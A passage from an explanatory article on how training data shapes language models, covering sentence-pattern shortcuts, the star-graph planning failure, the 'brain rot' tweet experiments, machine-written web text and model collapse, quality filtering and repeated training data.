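| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 21,606 artificial examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, so a sentence might state only that Paris has "a fundamental association with" France. To test the model across subjects, the researchers put a pair such as Paris and France into a pattern the model had seen with another kind of fact.

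Accuracy then fell from 0.94 to 0.40, although the new sentence described the link just as well. Within the subject, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but replacing them with random words lowered accuracy, so the model needed a reasonably fluent sentence as well as the right sequence of parts of speech. Model size made little difference to the drop between subjects, since accuracy for the version with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.93 to 0.42. Larger models handled paraphrases within the subject better. Versions with and without earlier post-training showed the same overall pattern.

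These results show that models can learn the shortcut, but not how common it is. In the artificial data, the pattern perfectly predicted the subject. The wording was so vague that the pattern was also almost the only clue to which kind of fact the sentence called for, so relying on it was useful.

The evidence on existing models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues used prompts from a public instruction dataset, including one task of labeling the sentiment of tweets. For each model, they counted a template as within the subject if the model had answered correctly with it, and as across subjects if it hadn't. They then tested reworded versions of the templates. When the rewording used synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy on the tweets was 0.69 within the subject and 0.36 across subjects, and GPT-4o-mini's was 1.00 and 0.44. But this way of sorting templates would produce a gap in any model that is sensitive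 to wording, because a rewording of a prompt that worked is more likely to work than a rewording of one that failed, whatever caused the failure.

Llama 4 Maverick gave a different result on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy with synonyms barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81, and it did about equally well with the nonsensical prompts. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorized the answers. They call their results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they don't know whether those models trained on the dataset. They did not test reasoning models.

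Test designers now try to guard against this kind of cue. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect, splits its questions equally between two phrasings because its designers found that models might still exploit patterns in the wording.

### A planning puzzle

The shortcuts described so far all depend on something misleading in the text, the prompt or the test. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found one that appears even when every training answer is correct. Their puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point.

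Take a graph with two paths, 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→1. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 1. The correct answer is 5, 3, 7, 1. An easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backward, because only 7 leads to 1 and only 3 leads to 7. During ordinary next-token training, however, the model sees the correct earlier part of the answer each time it predicts the next number:

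| Answer so far | Next number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Work backward from 1, because 5 leads to both 3 and 8 |
| 5, 3 | 7 | Find the link that starts at 3 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 1 | Find the link that starts at 7 |

Looking up a link is easy, so the model soon learns to predict 7 and 1 that way. It could have learned to trace the path backward by predicting these numbers, but it no longer needs to. That leaves only the 3 to learn planning from, and a partly correct trace doesn't help predict it, because one wrong step leads to an arbitrary number. With $C$ possible operations at each of $l$ steps, the model may have to search through about $C^l$ combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue this informally and do not prove it.

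Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different numbers. These included a small transformer (the usual design for language models), a pretrained version of GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design. The models learned the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they succeeded about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. When given a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face.

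To remove the cheat, the researchers replaced the earlier part of the answer with placeholder tokens during training, so the models had to work out every number from the graph alone. On some of the easier graphs, the models could then solve new puzzles. They learned the later numbers first, as they would if working backward. On most graphs, though, the task became so hard that the models couldn't even fit the training data. Writing the answers in reverse, as 1, 7, 3, 5, worked much better, because every step is then a simple lookup. Even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle in that form.

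Later experiments support the diagnosis. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls it an open question whether ordinary next-token training can teach the task. Some modified pretraining objectives do better. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test puzzle with five paths of length five, while models that predicted several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that some of these alternatives do better with new graphs in every batch than with a fixed set of 200,000.

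These results come from small models and an artificial puzzle. Pretraining didn't fix the problem in GPT-2, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models. They suspect that the same problem affects story writing, where an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, but they have no experiment showing this.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

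A model that writes out its reasoning could trace the path backward and then copy it out forward. This should avoid the failure on the star graph, since each written step would be one of the lookups that models learned easily in the reversed version. Writing down intermediate results can also avoid an exponentially long search. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which a small model learned to find shortest paths from examples that showed the working before the answer. But the model learned inefficient working more readily than efficient working, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily produce good methods.

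Reasoning models also do well on most of the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of these tasks, varying how long the models reasoned. All three scored above 98% on the question about John's pet at every length, and Sonnet 4 did so even with reasoning turned off, so reasoning can't fully explain the improvement since 2023. On most other tasks, longer reasoning helped or made little difference, but on altered quotations Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

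Longer reasoning can also strengthen other shortcuts. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, they described the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked only how many rooms there were. The models often recognized the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognize.

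In another test, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as the model reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but the results are a reason not to assume that reasoning fixes shortcuts in general. These experiments didn't test whether reasoning helps with sentence patterns.

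### Data or objective?

A shortcut comes from the data if better text would remove it without any change to the training objective. This is probably true of sentence patterns. If each pattern appeared with many subjects, it would no longer predict any one of them, and Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence structure within each subject for this reason. Myths also come from the data, since a model trained on pages without them would have none to copy.

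The star graph is different, because its training answers contain no errors and the test puzzles come from the same source. More puzzles of the same kind wouldn't prevent the shortcut, because looking up the next link works on all of them. The failure comes from training the model to predict each token given the correct earlier ones. But reversing the order in which the answers are written solved the problem without changing the objective, and putting the working before the answer should have a similar effect.

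A perfect next-token predictor would still repeat a myth that most pages share, as in the Great Wall example, but it would choose the right path on the star graph every time. A model that guesses among five paths has a loss of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61 nats, on the first step, where zero is possible. The objective therefore rewards planning here, but ordinary training fails to produce it.

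## Does text written for attention, or by machines, harm the models trained on it?

Language models learn popular myths and repeated sentence patterns from their training text, so a change in what people publish could make later models worse. Two recent changes worry researchers. Social media rewards posts that attract attention, and language models now write a large share of new web articles. Both kinds of text have harmed models in experiments, but the damage was worst when models were trained almost entirely on such text.

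### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, further trained existing language models on posts from Twitter (now X). They started with a public collection of one million posts and defined junk in two ways.

The first definition was based on engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second definition was based on content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled tweets as junk if they contained material such as clickbait, conspiracy theories or exaggerated claims, and the tweets it labeled high-quality were the control. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Every training set had about 1.22 million tokens.

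The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the full set of tweets three times, using the ordinary next-token loss. This weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so they then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of instructions and responses before testing it.

The table shows the results for Llama 3. The reasoning test consists of grade-school science questions, with a prompt to think step by step. In the long-context test, the model has to find the most common words in a long text.

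| Share of junk | Reasoning (junk by engagement) | Common words (junk by engagement) | Reasoning (junk by content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 |

After training on short, popular tweets alone, Llama 3 got 501 science questions wrong. In 74.8% of these cases it answered without any reasoning, and in another 12% it made no plan or left out steps it had planned.

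More training only partly repaired the damage. With 50,000 instruction examples instead of 5,000, Llama 3 was still 17.3 points below its original reasoning score, compared with 20 points before. The gap on the full set of long-context tests shrank more, from about 23 points to 9. Further training on ordinary web text helped less. The instruction examples were general-purpose, so we don't know whether worked solutions to reasoning problems would have done better.

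Llama 3 skipped far fewer reasoning steps when it revised its answers using criticism from GPT-4o-mini. After six rounds, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When it relied on its own criticism instead, it made more errors than before. Some of the decline may therefore have come from a habit of answering too quickly, although GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the missing reasoning.

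### How much of the damage came from junk?

The control tweets also lowered Llama 3's reasoning score, which was 77.2 without any extra pretraining. Xing and colleagues repeated the procedure with ordinary web pages and with randomly chosen tweets to find out how much harm the procedure itself did. In the last column, a higher score means the model complied more with harmful requests.

| Text used for extra training | Reasoning | All long-context tests | Harmful compliance |
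|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary web pages account for about half of the 20-point fall in reasoning. The original model had learned most of what it knew from web pages, so their quality is probably not the cause. More likely, a short burst of narrow training disrupts a finished chatbot, and short, popular tweets disrupt it more. The long-context results are better evidence that tweets do harm, because web pages did little harm there.

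The engagement measure also combines length and popularity, which are only weakly related. When the researchers separated them, training on short tweets gave a reasoning score 10 points lower than training on long ones, and training on popular tweets gave a score 16.6 points lower than training on unpopular ones. Length mattered more than popularity on the long-context tests. The model saw only the words and not the number of likes, so popular tweets must differ in what they say or how they say it. The short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the control tweets, but their vocabulary was no less varied and they contained fewer duplicates. The researchers did not test the effect of topic.

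The size of the effect depended on the model and the training settings. Qwen3 4B, the newest model, scored 90.3 on reasoning after training on control tweets and 86.4 after training on junk, and its long-context results barely changed. Llama 3's score for psychopathy, on a multiple-choice test about how to act in various situations, rose from 2.2 to 39.7 with control tweets and 75.7 with junk. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 1 or less in all three conditions. When the researchers made each adjustment to Llama 3's parameters ten times smaller, the junk did much less damage, but the model also learned less from the tweets.

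The biggest difference from normal pretraining is the lack of other text. When junk was defined by its content, which is closer to the worry about attention-seeking style, replacing a fifth of it with better tweets removed the whole loss in reasoning. When junk was defined by engagement, a model trained on 20% junk scored only about one point below a model trained on none. In a full pretraining mix, tweets would appear among trillions of tokens of other text, and a model could learn to treat them as a separate kind of writing.

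Experiments that trained models from scratch also suggest that mixing protects them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text and added either strings of made-up words or extra pages with their words in random order. The added text hurt a model with 15 million parameters. But a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Scrambled pages still contain some information, since one about France is likely to include the word "Paris". The experiments measured prediction loss on other text, so they don't show the effect on reasoning. Mohri and colleagues also warn that false text that looks exactly like good text could still do harm.

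No independent group seems to have replicated the brain rot study. Its results are a good reason to be careful about further training a finished model on social media posts, but they are weak evidence that such posts harm a model when they are a small part of its pretraining data.

### How much of the web do machines write?

In the most widely quoted estimate, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the search-marketing firm Graphite reports that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were written mostly by language models. The share rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite sampled 55,400 articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three AI detectors. Each wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles published before ChatGPT.

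Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026) points out that Graphite advertises itself as an AI-powered agency for search rankings, so alarm about the quality of web content helps its business. Graphite's sample also included only pages with a hidden label that lets search engines identify them as articles. This may overrepresent sites that try hard to rank well, which are also likely to use AI.

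The Pew Research Center, which has no such interest, used a different detector on all kinds of English-language web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages in a July 2026 sample, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch. In January 2026, the rate was about 9% for .com addresses and 1% for .edu and .gov. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT's launch, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate.

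The two estimates are compatible, since articles are only one kind of page. Both are well below the 90% by 2026 that Europol forecast in a 2022 report, according to *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025). Neither estimate is reliable for text that a person and a model wrote together. For training, the machine-written share of a whole crawl matters more than the share of new articles, and it is still fairly low because crawls contain many years of older pages.

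### How rare facts disappear

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when models train on text from earlier models. Suppose that 1,000 human-written pages contain 100 rare facts, each on a different page. A model learns to reproduce these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages, and the next model trains only on those. Each new page has a 0.1% chance of containing a given rare fact, so the chance that all of them leave it out is

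$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

About 37 of the 100 facts therefore disappear in the first generation. They can't come back, because they aren't in the next model's training data. Some of the others appear on two or three pages by chance, but can still disappear later. Facts that started on ten pages last much longer.

| Generations of machine text | Lost facts that began on 1 page | Lost facts that began on 10 pages |
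|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Almost none |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

These losses come from sampling alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained models, where rare events vanish and the output narrows.

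### What happens when human text stays in the mix

If the original 1,000 pages stay in the training set, no fact can disappear completely, because at least one page always contains it. Researchers call this accumulating data, as opposed to replacing it. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on simple statistical models and on fine-tuned language models, and found that errors can grow without limit when new data replaces the old, but stay bounded when data accumulates.

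However, keeping the old pages doesn't give a model anything new to learn, and a real crawl adds new human text mixed with unlabeled machine text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this case for a very simple model, a bell curve in one or more dimensions. Each round adds new data, with a share $\alpha$ from the current model and the rest from the true distribution, and then refits the model to all the data so far, without labels to tell the two sources apart.

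They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one for any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, so in the long run it is enough for 1% of each round's data to be new human data. The human share can even shrink toward zero, if it shrinks slowly enough. A share of about $1/\ln t$ in round $t$ is enough for the curve to approach the true one, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not. With no new human data at all, the expected squared error in the curve's center never disappears, but it never exceeds twice its value in the first round.

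The speed of learning is less reassuring. With batches of equal size and $N$ data points in total, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N} \;\text{ if } \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{N^{2(1-\alpha)}} \;\text{ if } \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

As long as machines supply less than half of the new data, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with human data alone. At a machine share of 90% it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times. By Graphite's count, the machine share of new web articles is close to half, the point where learning starts to slow down, though that threshold was derived for bell curves and may not apply to language models. Filtering out machine data helps most when machines supply most of the new data but people still add a meaningful amount. With a million data points and a machine share of 90% to 95%,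 filtering would cut the squared error about 1,000-fold. At 99% the gain is smaller, because little human data is left.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. It improved on its starting quality whenever each round included some real pictures, but not otherwise. When most of the new pictures were generated, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

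A 2026 paper in *Physical Review Letters* makes an even stronger claim. According to King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), the researchers proved that a single outside data point prevents collapse in a family of simple statistical models, however much machine-generated data there is. One point can't restore thousands of lost facts, so avoiding collapse in this sense is presumably much weaker than recovering the original distribution. The researchers still plan to test the idea on neural networks.

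Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a bell curve fitted to 90% machine data collapses even though its error eventually goes to zero.

Developers such as the K2 Team train on trillions of synthetic tokens, so text isn't bad training data just because a machine wrote it. The greater risk may be that different chatbots make the same mistakes. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, machine data comes from a fitted curve whose errors are random and shrink as the fit improves, but chatbots have consistent habits, at least in style. Pew Research Center found that em dashes were about twice as common on web pages in January 2026 as three years earlier, and that sentences of the form "it's not just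 X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

If chatbots also share factual errors, new human text may not correct them. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This can happen when the synthetic data comes from a source that never improves. Suppose a chatbot wrote 10% of the pages about a battle and always gave the same wrong date. If nothing else distinguishes those pages from the rest, the best next-token predictor will assign that date a 10% probability, however many pages the crawl collects.

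## Does filtering the web for quality help?

Filtering helps most when a developer has far more text than it has the computing power to train on, because training on filtered pages raises test scores faster than training on unfiltered ones. The advantage shrinks as models grow and train for longer, and in one set of experiments it disappeared. The usual filter scores a page by how closely it resembles a small set of trusted text. This is a narrower measure than quality, and there is little evidence that it favors true statements over false ones.

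### How a filter scores a page

Developers usually begin with simple rules that discard repetitive pages, near-copies of other pages, and pages in the wrong language. A classifier then ranks the rest. To build one, a developer needs a trusted set, a small collection of text that serves as the standard for quality. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the trusted set behind DCLM, a widely used public dataset, combines instruction data generated by language models with high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Ordinary web pages serve as the examples of low quality, although *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that many of them are well written.

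*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A program first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The developer then trains a classifier to tell trusted documents from ordinary ones, using equal numbers of each. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the page is to come from the trusted set. The developer keeps only the pages that score above a chosen cut-off. DCLM keeps the top 10% of the pages that have already passed the rules.

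FineWeb-Edu, another popular filter, instead uses a language model to rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trains a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Developers typically keep pages with a predicted rating of at least 3.

The score from a trusted set has an exact meaning. Let $p_T(x)$ be the probability of page $x$ in the trusted set and $p_C(x)$ its probability in the crawl. Because the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the best possible score as

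$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_C(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_C(x)}.$$

The score rises whenever $r$ rises, so the filter ranks pages by this likelihood ratio. A page does well if it is common in the trusted set or rare in the crawl. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
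| Textbook explanation | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everyday how-to answer | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Product listing | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

How-to answers are four times as common in the trusted set as textbook explanations, but they rank lower because the crawl contains so many of them. A developer who sets the cut-off at 0.8 discards all the how-to answers.

### Higher test scores, but worse prediction of trusted text

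Developers often assume that a filter works by finding more text like the trusted set. If so, training on the filtered pages should make a model better at predicting the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on a public web collection, which they filtered using several trusted sets and many cut-offs. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training.

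As filtering became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, generally improved, but prediction loss on the trusted set usually fell and then rose. With two of the trusted sets, a model trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the trusted text worse than one trained on unfiltered pages.

The likelihood ratio explains this. Above the cut-off, pages appear in the filtered set in the same proportions as in the crawl, and below it they don't appear at all. Since $p_C(x) = p_T(x)/r(x)$, the distribution of the filtered set is

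$$p_F(x) \propto \begin{cases} p_T(x)/r(x) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ is above the cut-off,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the trusted set without anything that resembles ordinary web pages. In the example, a strictly filtered model never trains on how-to answers, so it predicts a fifth of the trusted set badly. Nait Saada and colleagues checked the explanation by dividing one trusted set into ten parts according to score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the test questions, which would explain why test scores improved anyway.

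They also report that filtered text can beat trusted text. They treated the top 20% of the crawl as a large trusted set, used it to train a second filter, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. However, the 20% was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment comes close to comparing a strict filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

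Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a test of whether filter scores measure quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean data should predict even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made pages dirty by scrambling the words, but not when they sorted pages by filter score. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those groups. The researchers conclude that the score mainly reflects similarity of style and subject, though their test supports this only indirectly because it doesn't measure style.

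The researchers also found that when they used instruction data as the trusted set, the classifier gave short pages higher scores, because the trusted documents were shorter than ordinary pages. The bias went away only when they matched the lengths of the two groups. The classifier had learned a spurious correlation between length and quality, the same way a language model might.

### Can writers fool a filter?

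Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that filters that respond to style are easy to fool. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three filters for educational value. The average score from FineWeb-Edu rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia filters rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6.

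Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cut-off of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or lower. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Part of the rise may reflect real improvement, because a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page easier to learn from. The language model may also have added or corrected facts despite its instructions.

Some of the error comes from the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria as the language model, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

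The study shows that people could game a quality filter by imitating Wikipedia's style, but it doesn't show that anyone is doing so to get into training sets. Pages could also gain an advantage by accident. A trusted set like DCLM's, which contains text from language models, probably favors web pages that chatbots wrote.

Filters can favor some subjects too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which used Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as its trusted set, and applied it to opinion articles from American high school newspapers. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas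 also scored somewhat higher.

The same researchers compared the filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. Its scores for essays from an English exam correlated only weakly with the graders' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay topic. This was a simple filter that counted words and short phrases, so newer ones may do better. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), for example, scores factual accuracy separately from other educational qualities. But a classifier that sees only the page can't look anything up, so its accuracy score is limited by what it learned in training.

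### How much computing power does better data save?

Filtered data can still be useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the benefit by training small models on different combinations of model design and dataset. They used one published design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

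At a scale of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the newer datasets cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, but warns that such estimates could change by almost a factor of ten under different assumptions.

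The 12-fold figure covers more than filtering. The 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, datasets drew on the whole web and were built with better methods for extracting text. Because the comparison used small models, it also understates the value of new model designs, many of which are meant to make very large training runs possible.

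Some of the gain may also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* hid benchmark questions in a large web collection and found that DCLM's classifier tended to rank them highly. After a filter like this, any leaked questions make up a larger share of the training set, so a model's test scores could rise without a matching rise in ability.

The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, takes a more flexible approach than a single cut-off. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team collected 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then every document that shared an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark. A program sorted the rest into 200 groups, using 40 topics and five quality bands. The quality bands have separate thresholds for prose, code and mathematics, so that proofs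 aren't held to the standards of essays.

The team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the 200 groups, and measured their benchmark scores. It fitted a regression to these results to predict the score of any mixture, and used the predictions to decide how often to sample from each group. Low-quality pages can stay in the training set but be sampled less often, which Held considers useful because models will encounter messy text in practice. The method still depends on small models and benchmark scores. If larger models tolerate poor text better, the resulting mixture will be too selective for them.

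### When no filter beats every filter

Patel and Han acknowledge that curation might matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. The main evidence for this comes from Mohri and colleagues, who tested which dataset produces the best model when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They compared about 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it.

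| Filter | Share of the pool kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (all of these and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, in some cases with many passes over the text, and measured prediction loss on three other datasets of cleaned, educational and synthetic text. The raw crawl was the worst choice with little computing power but the best with the most computing power. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw crawl than on the first four filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the raw crawl than with any of the five filtered versions.

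DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the pool is only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with about 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, but the raw crawl still performed better.

Their experiments with scrambled pages, which hurt a small model but helped a larger one, suggest why. A simplified mathematical model gives the same pattern. Suppose a linear model has a capacity of $r$, and the text contains several kinds of pattern whose importance is $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The lowest achievable error is then

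$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}.$$

When capacity is small, patterns in junk text can displace useful ones. Once $r$ is large enough to cover every pattern, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. This result assumes that the model can tell from the input which kind of text it is reading. That assumption fails on the first token, when nothing yet indicates whether a page is scrambled. Scrambled pages improved predictions over whole documents, but not on that token.

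Mohri and colleagues found that, with a 1-billion-parameter model, the raw crawl overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten passes over a 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that the unfiltered data would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ operations.

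That is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest recent training runs, $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, though the paper also cites a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so four passes over the full crawl at that budget would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also extrapolates from pools that were at most 1/24,000 of the crawl. It is weaker evidence about when developers should stop filtering than for the general trend that the best filter gets looser as computing power grows.

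### New pages or repeated ones?

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large computing budget has to train on it more than once. In earlier experiments summarized in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

Adjusting the training settings can extend this limit. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The ten passes gave better test scores, even for a model with 12.6 billion parameters. The researchers had to increase weight decay to get this result. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, which discourages memorization. Doubling it raised the 12.6-billion-parameter model's score after ten passes from 0.489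 to 0.523. One pass over the same amount of new DCLM-Baseline text would have given 0.550.

Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which copes less well with repetition. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computing power because most of the parameters are inactive for any given token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. It kept the total amount of training text fixed and varied how much of it was repeated.

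The dense models got slightly worse when trained on the same text eight times, and the mixture-of-experts models were already getting worse at four. The mixture-of-experts models still did better than the dense models up to 16 repetitions, but did worse at 32. The router's assignment of tokens to experts stabilized early, so each expert was probably trained on the same small share of the text repeatedly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, reduced the damage considerably, but no method matched the results from new text.

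Jha and colleagues also compared the two extremes of filtering. One pass over raw crawl text gave lower prediction loss than 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. When the number of passes was equal, more heavily filtered text was better. They expect moderate filtering with moderate repetition to beat both extremes.

These results are easier to reconcile when we count how many passes over each filtered dataset training would require. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, and RefinedWeb's rules would keep about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion in the full crawl. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, which would take about one pass over the data kept by RefinedWeb's rules, but almost nine over DCLM-Baseline.

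| Tokens used in training | Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Passes over RefinedWeb | Passes over the raw crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
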